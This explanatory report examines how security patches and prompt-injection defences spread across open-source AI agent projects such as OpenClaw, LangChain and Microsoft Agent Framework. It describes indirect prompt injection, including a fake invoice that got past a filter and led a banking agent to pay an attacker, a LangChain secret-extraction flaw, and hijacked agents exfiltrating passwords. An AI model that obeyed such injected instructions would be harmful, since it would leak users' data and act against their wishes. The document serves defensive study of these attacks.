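# How safety practices spread or stall across open-source AI agent projects

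## Open-source agents and the stages a safety measure passes through

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks. Given a goal, the model picks an action, such as opening a file or searching the web, then uses the result to pick the next one until the task is done. An agent is open source when its developers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Developers usually start from an agent framework, which is software that connects a language model to tools, memory and a control loop. They then add packages and plug-ins that other people maintain.

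Safety measures (anything that lowers the risk from an agent) have to pass through all these groups. When a researcher finds a flaw in one package or publishes a defence against a new attack, the people running agents usually don't benefit until several separate groups have acted. Some measures reach them within weeks, while others are weakened along the way or stop partway.

### The parts of an agent and who controls them

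OpenClaw is a good example of an open-source agent project. It is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own device and takes requests through messaging apps. Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in November 2025. By late August 2026, it had about 388,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

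Suppose a user asks OpenClaw, over Telegram, to summarise a web page. In the architecture described in *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), the message first reaches a gateway, which checks the sender and routes the request. A runtime splits the request into steps, adds relevant material from memory, and sends everything to a language model. If the model's reply calls for a tool, the runtime acts through an "execution node", a connection to the browser, the command line or the file system, and turns the result into an answer.

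Different people control different parts of an open-source agent. The model usually belongs to a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, and OpenClaw lets the user switch between models. The framework belongs to its maintainers, the people or organisations authorised to accept changes and publish releases. OpenClaw's maintainers include staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and an engineer at the software company Red Hat, and most of them have day jobs elsewhere.

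The framework depends on other packages, many of which have dependencies of their own. Nobody at OpenClaw picked these transitive dependencies. According to OpenClaw's packaging documentation, the main package does not include its full set of libraries, which the installer fetches during setup. The maintainers can choose among library versions and drop libraries they distrust, but they cannot publish a fix in somebody else's library. Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, told GitHub that recent attacks on software suppliers had pushed the team to cut core dependencies and get to know the people behind the rest.

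Add-ons come next, including those that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. Whoever publishes a server controls both its code and the wording that describes its tools. That wording matters more than it would in ordinary software because the model reads it when deciding what to do. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) therefore argues that reviewers need to know what authority a server presents to the agent as well as which package is installed. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) points out that a server declares its tools' inputs and outputs but not the powers it needs, so one advertised as a file search could also run arbitrary commands.

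A skill is a bundle of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an agent a new ability. Its author controls it, and in OpenClaw it runs with all of the agent's privileges on the machine. Users find skills and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers in public catalogues called registries, but a listing is weak evidence of safety. The official MCP Registry checks that a publisher owns the name it uses but leaves scanning server code to others, according to the protocol's documentation. Under the registry's moderation policy, users should assume little or no moderation.

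The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, comes last. The operator picks the model, installs the skills, provides the passwords and decides when to update. Nobody in the chain can update everything, because maintainers cannot install the fixes they write on other people's computers, and the operators who can install them usually cannot write their own.

Prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an outsider's instructions, shows how awkward this is. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) separates direct injection, where the attacker types to the agent, from indirect injection, where the attacker controls something the agent reads. The web page in the example above might contain hidden text instructing the agent to disclose private information. The text enters through the browser, the model fails to tell it apart from the user's request,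 and the runtime carries out the next action. The model company can train for resistance, the framework's maintainers can require approval before risky actions, and the operator can keep valuable credentials off the machine. Each of these measures helps somewhat, but no one party can take them all.

Projects differ in how much of an agent they supply:

- LangChain is a framework for building agents, and LangChain also maintains LangGraph, the runtime beneath it, and Deep Agents, a fuller kit with planning and file tools.
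- OpenHands is a ready-made agent for software development.
- OpenClaw is a finished assistant that an individual can install and talk to.
- MCP supplies a specification and the development kits for following it, which Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts at more than 400 million downloads a month.

### Four kinds of safety measure

A patch changes code to remove a particular flaw. In December 2025, LangChain's maintainers issued an important patch for langchain-core, the framework's central package. LangChain often converts its internal objects into plain data and reads them back later, marking its own objects with the key "lc". The functions that wrote the data did not neutralise that key when it appeared in data from a user, so an attacker could plant a counterfeit object. When LangChain read that object back, the program could fill in a secret from the computer's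 environment, such as the password for a paid service.

The attacker did not need direct access to the stored data. Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, which reproduces the project's own notice, gives the model's output as the most common route. The attacker shapes that output through prompt injection, and ordinary features of the framework then store and reload it. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 escape the key, so the framework treats planted content as plain data when reloading it.

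The same releases changed a default. LangChain's loading functions used to look up secrets in the environment unless a developer turned this off, and now they do so only if a developer turns it on. A safer default protects people who have never heard of the flaw, but one line of code can reverse it, and it may break programs that relied on the old behaviour. OpenClaw's maintainers ran into the same problem when they tightened restrictions on the agent's workspace and users complained.

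Built-in controls limit or check an agent while it runs. Deep Agents has a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. According to LangChain's documentation, the sandbox is optional, so a developer can build on Deep Agents without using it.

Project practices change how maintainers work without changing anything on the user's machine. OpenClaw's maintainers judge incoming reports against a file named SECURITY.md, which defines whom the software trusts. This saves them a lot of work, since the project had 1,309 security advisories opened on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026, by OpenClaw's count. In their guidance, the maintainers assume that each gateway has one trusted operator. If several people share an agent and one of them misuses its tools, the maintainers regard that as expected behaviour, and they advise groups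 to separate their agents and turn on sandboxing. A practice like this can speed up the repair of real flaws, but it can also make some risks the operator's responsibility in advance.

### From discovery to installation

A measure that ends up protecting someone normally goes through five events:

1. Someone finds a flaw or devises a defence.
2. A maintainer of the relevant project accepts a change.
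3. A release carries the change.
4. Downstream projects take the release. (A project is downstream of those whose code it uses, and they are upstream of it.)
5. An operator installs the result.

The total delay is the time from the first event to the last, which is the sum of the four stage delays between them:

total delay = time to acceptance + time to release + time to downstream uptake + time to installation

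The exposure window starts at the release, so it covers the last two terms. An operator who installs a framework directly can skip the fourth event, but for a fix in a transitive dependency, that event may have to be repeated for every project in between. If a project never adopts the release, the total delay can't be calculated for operators who depend on that project. An average over completed updates excludes those operators, so it makes the process look faster than it is.

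The early stages of LangChain's December patch have known dates. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found the flaw, reported it on 4 December and heard back from the maintainers the next day. The company dates the public advisory, a notice that names the flaw, the affected versions and the fixed version, to 24 December. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, is timestamped late on 23 December. The public fix therefore came a little under three weeks after the report. The later stages can't be dated from either source because they happened separately inside each application that used LangChain.

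Some delay is deliberate. Rules that MCP's maintainers adopted in July 2026 require at least twelve months between a feature's formal deprecation and its removal (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). Companies wanted assurance that working systems would not suddenly break. As a result, a feature deprecated for being unsafe could remain in the specification for another year. Operators also have reasons to wait. OpenClaw 2.0 moved users' saved sessions into a new database format in August 2026, and Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, advised people to make a backup before upgrading.

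### Fast arrival, partial protection

Fidelity is how much of a safety measure's original protection remains in the version a project ships. It can be low even when the measure passes through every stage quickly, so delay alone is not enough to judge whether the shipped version still works.

LangChain's December releases restricted which objects the loading functions would rebuild by default, but some older parts of the framework could still call those functions with the broad setting "all", which bypassed the narrower default. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), published on 8 May, also describes a way for some planted data to avoid the escaping step. It lists 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, the releases that carried the December fix, as vulnerable. An operator who installed that fix on its first day therefore had an incomplete defence for more than four months. The remaining hole was narrower, because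 an application was exposed only if it accepted structured data from outsiders, failed to check it, and used one of the affected features. For most operators, the December patch was surely still worth having.

A safety measure can also weaken without anyone changing it. OpenClaw has a guard that stops the model from changing sensitive settings, and it relied on a list of forbidden settings that the maintainers kept by hand. The list fell behind as they added settings to the program. By the time of OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, a model under an attacker's influence could alter settings that governed command execution and credential forwarding, even though the guard had been in the code the whole time.

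Two people running the same version of OpenClaw can also start with different protection, depending on how it was packaged. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine. Container images, which bundle a program with the environment it needs so that it runs the same way anywhere, expose the gateway more widely by default. OpenClaw's *Security* page documents this as a deliberate exception that operators should pair with authentication.

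A toy calculation shows how delay and fidelity combine over the year after a discovery. Fidelity here is the number of attacks the shipped measure stops, as a fraction of the number the original would stop. A measure with fidelity 0.2 that arrives after 10 days gives about 19 per cent of the protection that the original would have given from the first day. One with fidelity 0.9 that arrives after 180 days gives about 46 per cent. The numbers are invented, and the model overstates the protection from weak measures because it spreads attacks evenly over the year and across the possible routes, whereas a competent attacker looks for the route the measure left open.

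### Why patches leave a better trail than defences

Much more is known about how patches spread than about how research defences do, largely because patches are better recorded. A publicly disclosed flaw often gets a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The record for CVE-2025-68664, a flaw in LangChain, lists two fixed versions, which a program can compare with the version installed on a machine. Such records allowed Boysel (2026), in *Agentic AI Momentum Report*, to count roughly 9,200 unpatched CVEs across 116 agent projects in June 2026. Missing research defences would be hard to count this way.

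Even patches, which leave a record that anyone can check, are sometimes recorded late or incorrectly. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) shows that the text of the LangChain advisory entered the Python community's advisory database only on 29 June 2026, six months after the fix. A scanner that used only that database would have missed the flaw until then. OSV's original entry contains the opposite error, because it lists langchain-core 1.2.5 as affected although its description names 1.2.5 as a fixed version.

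A research paper on a defence describes a method and perhaps comes with some code. A framework's maintainers may then rewrite the idea, rename it, leave out the slow part, or ship it switched off. There is usually no catalogue number connecting the paper to the feature, and projects without the defence do not receive an advisory. Finding out whether a defence has spread means reading each project's code, and finding out how faithful each version is to the original means attacking it.

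Better inventories would help with the reading. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, their versions and their dependencies. *AgentFlow* (2026) proposes extending these lists to record which agents can call which tools and which guards protect high-impact actions, and it derives this information from source code. An outsider could then see that a project has a guard in front of a dangerous tool, but the list would not replace the attack test. OpenClaw's settings guard could have appeared on such a list the whole time its hand-kept entries were out of date.

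## How defences from research enter framework code

At each step of an agent's loop, the framework sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, runs the tool the model calls and adds the result to the conversation. Researchers have published defences against prompt injection for almost every point in that loop. The amount of work a defence creates for a framework's maintainers depends mostly on which point it changes.

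### Training the model and filtering what it reads

Model training requires the least from a framework. The model's developer trains it on tool results that contain planted instructions and rewards it for continuing with the user's request. A related method teaches the model to rank messages by sender, so that a developer's instructions take priority over text from a web page. The framework then has to give every message the right role. Microsoft's safety guidance for Agent Framework, its open-source framework for Python and .NET, warns developers never to put a user's text in a message with the system role, which has the most authority. Add-ons that supply context can insert messages in any role, so a badly written one could give untrusted text the same authority as a developer's instruction.

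This protection comes with the model, so an operator gains or loses it by switching models. It also makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, working as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, the last two figures would be about 38 and 99 per cent, so some targets seem to resist repeated attempts. Many others don't, and anyone who can post to a public website can try many times.

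Prompt-level defences need a few lines of framework code. A "reminder" puts a sentence before each tool result telling the model not to obey any instructions in the result. "Spotlighting" wraps the result in markers and tells the model never to follow instructions between them.

Detection filters need a hook between the tool and the model so that they can check a tool result before the model reads it. PIGuard is a small classifier trained to recognise injections. In a typical set-up, the framework splits the result into sentences, PIGuard scores each one, and the framework deletes those that look like injected instructions. DataFilter instead has a language model rewrite the result without the suspicious parts.

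Filters can fail because an attack doesn't have to look like an instruction. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a banking agent to pay a bill. The PIGuard filter removed a crude message addressed to the AI assistant, but it let through a version written as an ordinary invoice with new payee details, and the agent paid the attacker.

Some agents also filter commands before running them. The security company Adversa AI surveyed eleven popular open-source agents and found these filters inadequate in ten (SC Media, *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents*, 2026).

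### Restricting where data can flow

A third family of defences is built on the assumption that some injections will succeed, and limits what can happen next. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023 and on which the family's two best-known defences are based. One model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A second, "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

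CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) turns the plan into a program. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the total of the latest invoice to their accountant. The planning model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the total, and emails it to the accountant. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the source of every argument against a set of security policies. Text hidden in the invoice could make the quarantined model return the wrong total, but it couldn't add a step to the program or change the recipient.

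To adopt CaMeL, a framework's developers have to replace its ordinary loop with a program interpreter that tracks the origin of every value, and someone has to write the policies for each set of tools.

FIDES, from Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop and adds labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public or secret, in the simplest version). The conversation has a label too, and FIDES updates it whenever the model reads something:

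new conversation label = old conversation label ⊔ label of the new data

The join operation, written ⊔, takes the more restrictive value on each scale. One untrusted web page therefore makes the whole conversation untrusted. Confidentiality can also be a list of permitted readers, in which case the join keeps only the people on both lists. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads one email shared with Priya and another shared with Marco. Only Alex may read what the agent writes afterwards, so it can't send Marco a reply containing Priya's sales figures without asking.

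The version of FIDES in Microsoft Agent Framework handles an attack on a bug-sorting agent like this:

1. The agent reads a public bug report containing a hidden instruction to publish the project's passwords. The framework labels the report untrusted and public.
2. The model falls for the instruction and opens the password file. The framework allows this but labels the contents private, which makes the conversation both untrusted and private.
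3. The model tries to post the passwords as a comment. The developer has declared that the comment tool accepts only public material, so the framework blocks the call or asks a person.

FIDES can also hide untrusted text from the planning model, which then sees only a reference such as a variable name. This works well when the steps don't depend on the text, as in "send my last three emails to Slack", but is harder when they do, as in "if anyone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar". For those cases, Costa and colleagues let the quarantined model return a yes or no. An attacker can still influence the answer but can't fit new instructions into a single bit.

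Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o carried out 152 injected instructions. FIDES carried out 21 with its policies switched off and none with them on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks with the policies on, but the researchers inspected these and ruled them out. A more important limitation is that they marked a data field as untrusted whenever the benchmark contained an attack on it, while developers of real agents have to guess where attacks will come from.

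The experiment also shows why hiding text matters. When the researchers added the policies to an ordinary agent that did not hide text, its completion rate fell from 93.3 to 20.0 per cent on Slack tasks and from 98.8 to 37.5 per cent on banking tasks. With policies on, FIDES completed on average 8 per cent more tasks with GPT-4o than the ordinary agent did, and 16 per cent more with the reasoning model o1.

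The paper came out in May 2025, and FIDES reached the framework about a year later. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2026 in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which describes the feature as experimental and optional. Few research defences will have an easier route, because the researchers worked for the company that maintains the framework, and one of them, Shruti Tople, co-wrote the announcement.

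The maintainers had to add labels to the framework's message format. They also had to add code that runs before and after every tool call, a store for hidden text and a connection to a second model. The labels are kept outside the framework only if other software is changed to support them. GitHub's MCP server can now attach them to its results, and GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, can enforce some policies based on them, but users have to turn both features on.

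### Sandboxes and human approval

A sandbox limits the effects of the model's decisions without changing the decisions themselves. The framework starts a sandbox for the task, runs the model's code in it and returns the output. To support this, maintainers have to separate the part of the framework that runs code from the part that stores passwords and calls the model. A sandbox doesn't restrict tools that work outside it, so a hijacked agent that can send email can still send one it shouldn't.

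Human approval works at the same point in the loop. The framework holds the tool call, shows a person the tool and its arguments, and runs the call only if the person agrees. The framework also has to save its state while it waits and make sure the call it runs later is the one the person saw. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Microsoft's release notes, lists November repairs to this process. One tied approvals to the stored calls, and another stopped approval settings from leaking between agents when one agent uses another as a tool.

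According to *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), several agent frameworks have no built-in approval step. Microsoft Agent Framework has one, but by default it runs every tool without approval.

The best figures on what applications do come from *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), which covers applications that connect a model to MCP servers. The researchers' GitHub searches, which ran until June 2026, returned 21,355 repositories. They dropped tiny projects and those with fewer than ten stars, then used GPT-5 to pick out the genuine applications, which left 1,723. GPT-5 mini read selected files from each one and recorded which controls it found. Its labels matched the researchers' own in 98.3 per cent of cases on 50 applications they had classified by hand, and 96.5 per cent on a later random sample of 30.

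Almost all the applications (90.8 per cent) had logging, and 77.2 per cent let users choose in advance which servers or tools were active. Only 37.2 per cent required a person to approve a tool call before it ran. The most common combination, at 40.0 per cent, was logging and a list of permitted tools with no approval step. A fifth of the applications had neither a list nor an approval step, so the model could run any connected tool, even when following an injected instruction.

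These figures measure only whether a control exists in the code, which is a lenient test. For example, the application 5ire counts as having approval, even though its users can choose "always allow" for a tool and never be asked about it again. On the other hand, about a fifth of the sample were tools for building and testing AI systems, where approval may matter less. The study still shows that developers often leave out even a simple, well-known control, so immature research can't be the reason it is missing.

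### What the frameworks ship

The table shows selected controls in two leading frameworks, in OpenClaw and in two of the MCP applications. "Optional" means the control comes with the software but a developer or operator has to turn it on.

| Project | Control | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework (Python) | Human approval of tool calls | Optional | Microsoft, safety guidance |
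| Microsoft Agent Framework (Python) | FIDES labels and policies | Optional, experimental | Microsoft, FIDES documentation |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (Python) | Hyperlight sandbox for code | Separate package | Releasebot, 13 November 2026 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (.NET) | FIDES labels and policies | Absent, planned | Microsoft, FIDES documentation |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (.NET) | List of permitted hosts for web requests in declarative workflows | On by default | Releasebot, 9 November 2026 |
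| Microsoft Agent Framework (both) | Limits on input length and request rate | Absent | Microsoft, safety guidance |
| LangChain's Deep Agents | Sandbox | Optional | LangChain's documentation, 2026 |
| OpenClaw | Sandbox | Optional | OpenClaw's security guidance, 2026 |
| Autohand's code-cli | Human approval of tool calls | On by default | Majeed and colleagues, mid-2026 |
| NextChat | Human approval of tool calls | Absent | Majeed and colleagues, mid-2026 |

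The Python entries apply to version 1.26.0, from 13 November 2026. Four days later, someone uploaded two unauthorised versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, containing code that steals credentials. Neither is still on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages. On 25 November, Microsoft (2026) said it had taken the project's repository offline and had no date for restoring it.

FIDES is optional, and two agents that use it can have very different protection. A developer who turns it on gets blocking and text-hiding by default, but has to supply the second model. Without one, the quarantined model's answers are only placeholders. A trial mode applies the labels but blocks nothing.

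The treatment of unlabelled tools shows how much a default can matter. In the May announcement, Microsoft said that the framework treated a tool's output as trusted if the developer had forgotten to label it, and asked users whether a stricter rule would suit them. In its current documentation, Microsoft gives untrusted as the default. One forgotten label could let an attack through under the May rule, but is now more likely to block something legitimate, which a developer will at least notice.

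### ClawKeeper and the add-on route

Researchers can release defences without approval from a project's maintainers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawKeeper*, built a set of defences for OpenClaw and published the code in their own repository in March. A release like this doesn't change the standard OpenClaw installation, so it reaches only the operators who hear about it and install it.

ClawKeeper comes in three parts, which operators can combine:

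- The skill supplies written security rules and scripts that scan for problems on a schedule. It is the easiest part to install. It is also the weakest, because it relies on the model obeying the rules, and an attacker can tell the agent to remove them.
- The plug-in runs inside OpenClaw and enforces fixed rules in code. It adds little running cost but can miss attacks that its authors didn't foresee.
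- The watcher is a second agent that monitors the first from outside and can stop it or call for human confirmation. A hijacked agent would find it much harder to switch off. The operator has to run and pay for two agents.

On a scale of low, medium or high, Liu and colleagues rate the watcher highest for safety and the skill lowest. These are the designers' own ratings, and they mostly follow from each part's position.

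The ratings also show a drawback of add-ons. The plug-in scores lowest for compatibility because it depends on OpenClaw's internal workings, and somebody may have to repair it each time OpenClaw's maintainers change them. If the plug-in were part of OpenClaw, the maintainers' tests could catch the break before a release. The watcher needs only a channel for receiving events and sending commands, so it should keep working through more changes and could work with other agents.

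### Why strong defences stay optional

Maintainers have several possible reasons for leaving a defence out or switched off. The most obvious is that it stops the agent from doing its job. AutoDojo has the most useful numbers on this. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. The attacker is a separate model that can't see the model being tested or the defence. It writes a planted text and revises it over six rounds, based on how often it worked. The main test has 389 cases, which combine 57 user tasks with 21 attacker goals.

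Besides the defences described above, the test included three that restrict an agent's actions. Progent uses a model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls. DRIFT plans a sequence of steps and checks each action against it. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive detail, such as a payee, came from untrusted content rather than from the user. These are the results for agents running GPT-4o mini, in per cent:

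| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| Reminder | 68.4 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| Spotlighting | 59.6 | 51.7 | 46.8 |
| PIGuard | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| DataFilter | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| Progent | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| CaMeL | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROPE | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

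CaMeL stopped every attack, but it also prevented the agents from completing most tasks. It lowered task success by 25 to 51 percentage points across the five models, too much for any maintainer to enable it by default. PIGuard blocked every attempt at the fixed attack while lowering task success by 23 points, but it let through more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks. Small gaps in the table mean little because one task is worth almost two points and Ma and colleagues ran each test once.

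Lower task success doesn't explain everything, because Progent and ROPE reduced it by only 4 and 7 points here. But results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and daily life to test whether defences are usable in practice. When Ma and colleagues ran Progent on those tasks, completion fell from 46.7 to 6.7 per cent with GPT-4o mini and from 36.7 to 1.7 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In AgentDyn's own tests, CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. CaMeL needs policies written for each set of tools, so this result may reflect the work of adapting it to new tools more than the underlying idea.

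ROPE did better, completing 43.3 per cent of the AgentDyn tasks with GPT-4o mini and keeping the attack success rate below 3 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, task completion fell from 36.7 to 25.0 per cent. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also designed ROPE, which dates only from August 2026, so an independent test would be worthwhile before any framework adopts it.

Vague requests make the choice harder still. Ma and colleagues compared requests that spell out the action with ones that leave it to outside content, such as "do everything on my to-do list" with a link. Under the adaptive attack, PIGuard let through 17.3 per cent of attacks on fully specified requests and 54.2 per cent on open-ended ones, though the second figure rests on only 24 cases. Progent and DRIFT held up better, partly because they often permitted only reading on such tasks. That is safe but not much use, because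 people install assistants like OpenClaw largely to delegate such tasks.

Better models also weaken the case for heavy defences. With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 1.8 per cent of cases. CaMeL reduced this to 0.5 per cent but also cut completed tasks from 70.2 to 40.4 per cent. A maintainer could reasonably decide to rely on the model instead. I would be wary of relying too heavily on these figures, because the attacker had only six rounds of revision, and the Opus 4.5 figures show how much persistence can raise the success rate. *AgentDyn* also warns that its own attacks are weak against the newest models. The argument does not hold for operators who run a cheaper, less resistant model, which open-source frameworks allow.

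Developer effort is probably as big an obstacle as lost task success. Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers, but for each tool, someone has to describe the structure of its output, write a function that passes labels from inputs to results, and choose or write a policy. As a shortcut, Microsoft suggests inferring labels from the hints some servers publish about their tools, such as whether a tool only reads data, but those hints are only as reliable as the server's publisher. Framework maintainers can't do this work themselves because they don't know which tools their users will connect or which data those users consider secret.

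There is less evidence about latency. Microsoft acknowledges that FIDES adds work to every tool call and that hiding text requires a second model call, but it gives no measurements. Any delay would matter more in a chat assistant than in an agent that works overnight.

Microsoft's maintainers have given their own reasons for keeping FIDES experimental. Once an agent has read anything untrusted, the rest of its run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that content, so an agent that reads one public bug report may lose access to its most useful tools. The approval prompts show the user the tool and the label that caused the block, but not the full reasoning behind it. The quarantined model can answer only one question at a time. Microsoft advises developers not to use FIDES if all their data comes from one trusted source, the agent has no powerful tools, or they are still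 building a prototype.

I find this case convincing for FIDES as it stands. People learn to switch off a default that blocks legitimate work, and Microsoft makes a similar point about human approval, saying it scales poorly and erodes vigilance. Six months after the launch, the maintainers were still fixing faults in the protection itself. In version 1.26.0 they repaired several ways labels could go missing when an agent resumed an old conversation, and added an experimental option for labelling messages from add-ons.

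The same team has imposed simpler controls, even when they break existing programs. In .NET version 1.28.0, released in November 2026, workflows can send web requests only to hosts the developer has listed, and an empty list blocks all requests. The release also turned off file hooks in GitHub Copilot sessions and began hiding the details of tool errors unless a developer asks for them. Each change came with a short note on how to restore the old behaviour or adapt to the new one. A developer can list a few permitted hosts in minutes, whereas FIDES requires them to make a judgement about every data source and tool.

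## How maintainers receive, fix and announce vulnerabilities

Maintainers can spend months deciding whether to adopt a research defence, but a flaw in shipped code is more urgent because anyone who learns of it can attack the people running that code. Most established projects therefore practise coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and both sides keep it secret until users can install a fix. This period of secrecy is called an embargo.

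A flaw normally goes through these steps:

1. The finder sends a private report, usually by email or through a form on GitHub.
2. The maintainers triage it, which means deciding whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and which versions have it.
3. They write and test a fix.
4. They merge the fix into the main branch, the public copy of the code where development continues, and publish a release that includes it.
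5. They publish an advisory and request a CVE.
6. Public databases copy the advisory, and scanners that read those databases warn operators who have an affected version.

The OCaml security team, which handles reports about the OCaml programming language and its packages, promises in its written process to reply within three working days. It assigns each report to one member and usually sets a 90-day embargo. CNCF's *Handling vulnerability reports recipe card* (2026), from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and many other infrastructure projects, also recommends disclosure within 90 days, with the patch and advisory published together. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* adds preparatory steps, such as writing message templates, listing people to tell early and finding a contact at an organisation that can issue CVEs.

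### Reports and triage

A report can stall before anyone starts on a fix. LangChain's maintainers replied within a day when Cyata reported the December 2025 flaw, but other researchers have waited much longer. According to a timeline reproduced by Willison (2026), researchers reported serious flaws in the programming language PHP on 24 August 2026, and the PHP team acknowledged them on 21 September. Fixed versions came out on 21 October, 58 days after the report, and nearly half of that time had passed before work on the fix began.

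Someone who found a flaw in OCaml reported it privately, got no reply, and tried three more channels in November 2025, according to a message in Openwall's mailing-list archive (2026). Developers had a patch by 16 December. The next day, fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input, exposed further problems, and the final patch took until 24 December. Agent maintainers face the same steps, though PHP and OCaml aren't agent projects.

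Embarrassment can also discourage maintainers from handling vulnerabilities openly. *The CVE stigma* (2026), an essay by a long-time open-source contributor, describes people who reported vulnerabilities and met silence or hostility because maintainers felt accused. A maintainer who feels accused has a reason to fix the flaw without publishing an advisory.

Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes how triage has become harder as volunteers' inboxes fill with AI-written reports, many of them vague or wrong. Valsorda (2026), who maintains cryptography code for the Go language, argues that finding possible flaws is now easy and the bottleneck is working out which are real. Strangers can't help much with that, because maintainers still have to check whatever they send. However, Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said in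 a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that he found something worth examining in about 75 per cent of the reports he received.

Agent projects also have to decide what counts as a vulnerability. OpenClaw's maintainers assume a single trusted operator, so they and someone who reports a problem with a shared agent can agree on every technical detail but still disagree about whether it deserves an advisory.

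### OpenClaw's advisories

OpenClaw became popular before it had a mature disclosure process. It passed 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its relaunch under that name in January 2026, and security researchers arrived with the users. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April, in three waves:

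| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |

The first wave of advisories came from a coordinated audit. The second started while the maintainers were still merging fixes from the first, and its advisories were published almost three times as fast. By the third wave, more researchers had joined and the project's process had improved.

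*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 602 published advisories up to 15 May, which fits with the earlier count. The maintainers' figure of 1,309 opened advisories is much larger, probably because it includes private reports that they rejected, combined or had not yet published.

Zhang and colleagues needed the fix commit for each advisory, the recorded change that repaired the flaw, to study the flawed code. GitHub's advisory interface doesn't supply fix commits, so they looked up each advisory in OSV, which can. They couldn't find the fix commit for 130 of the 602 advisories (22 per cent). Those flaws may well have been fixed, and operators can still update to whatever version the advisory names. But without the commit, outsiders have trouble checking whether the repair is complete, and people who maintain modified copies of OpenClaw have trouble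 finding the change to copy.

*Security problems will appear*, from the maintainers of the widely used data-transfer program curl, argues that published advisory counts can't be used to compare projects, because a project with more advisories may have had more scrutiny or a lower bar for publishing. So 602 advisories in fifteen weeks don't prove that the code is terrible, and an obscure framework with no advisories may have had no reviewers.

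OpenClaw's advisory count also depends on how people divide up the flaws. If fifteen components contain the same mistake, the maintainers can publish one advisory or fifteen. Close scrutiny exposed the flaws, but they were already in the code and many were serious. Of the 446 advisories that Zhang and colleagues kept for analysis, 146 were rated high or critical, and the most common type, with 77 cases, was a failure to check properly whether someone was allowed to do something.

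### Many fixes for one fault

OpenClaw connects to messaging services such as Telegram and Slack through adapters, and each adapter has to decide whether the sender of a message may give the agent instructions. Suwansathit and colleagues examined 35 adapter advisories. In 13 of them, the adapter identified permitted senders by a name that people could change, when it should have used the permanent account number that the service assigns. Developers of different adapters had made this mistake independently.

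The maintainers repaired the adapters one at a time. Each repair fixed a real vulnerability and was small, often just removing the code that accepted names. But repairing the Telegram adapter doesn't fix the Matrix adapter or prevent the same flaw in new adapters. Suwansathit and colleagues propose a shared identity check that every adapter must use, which they argue would have prevented all 13 flaws.

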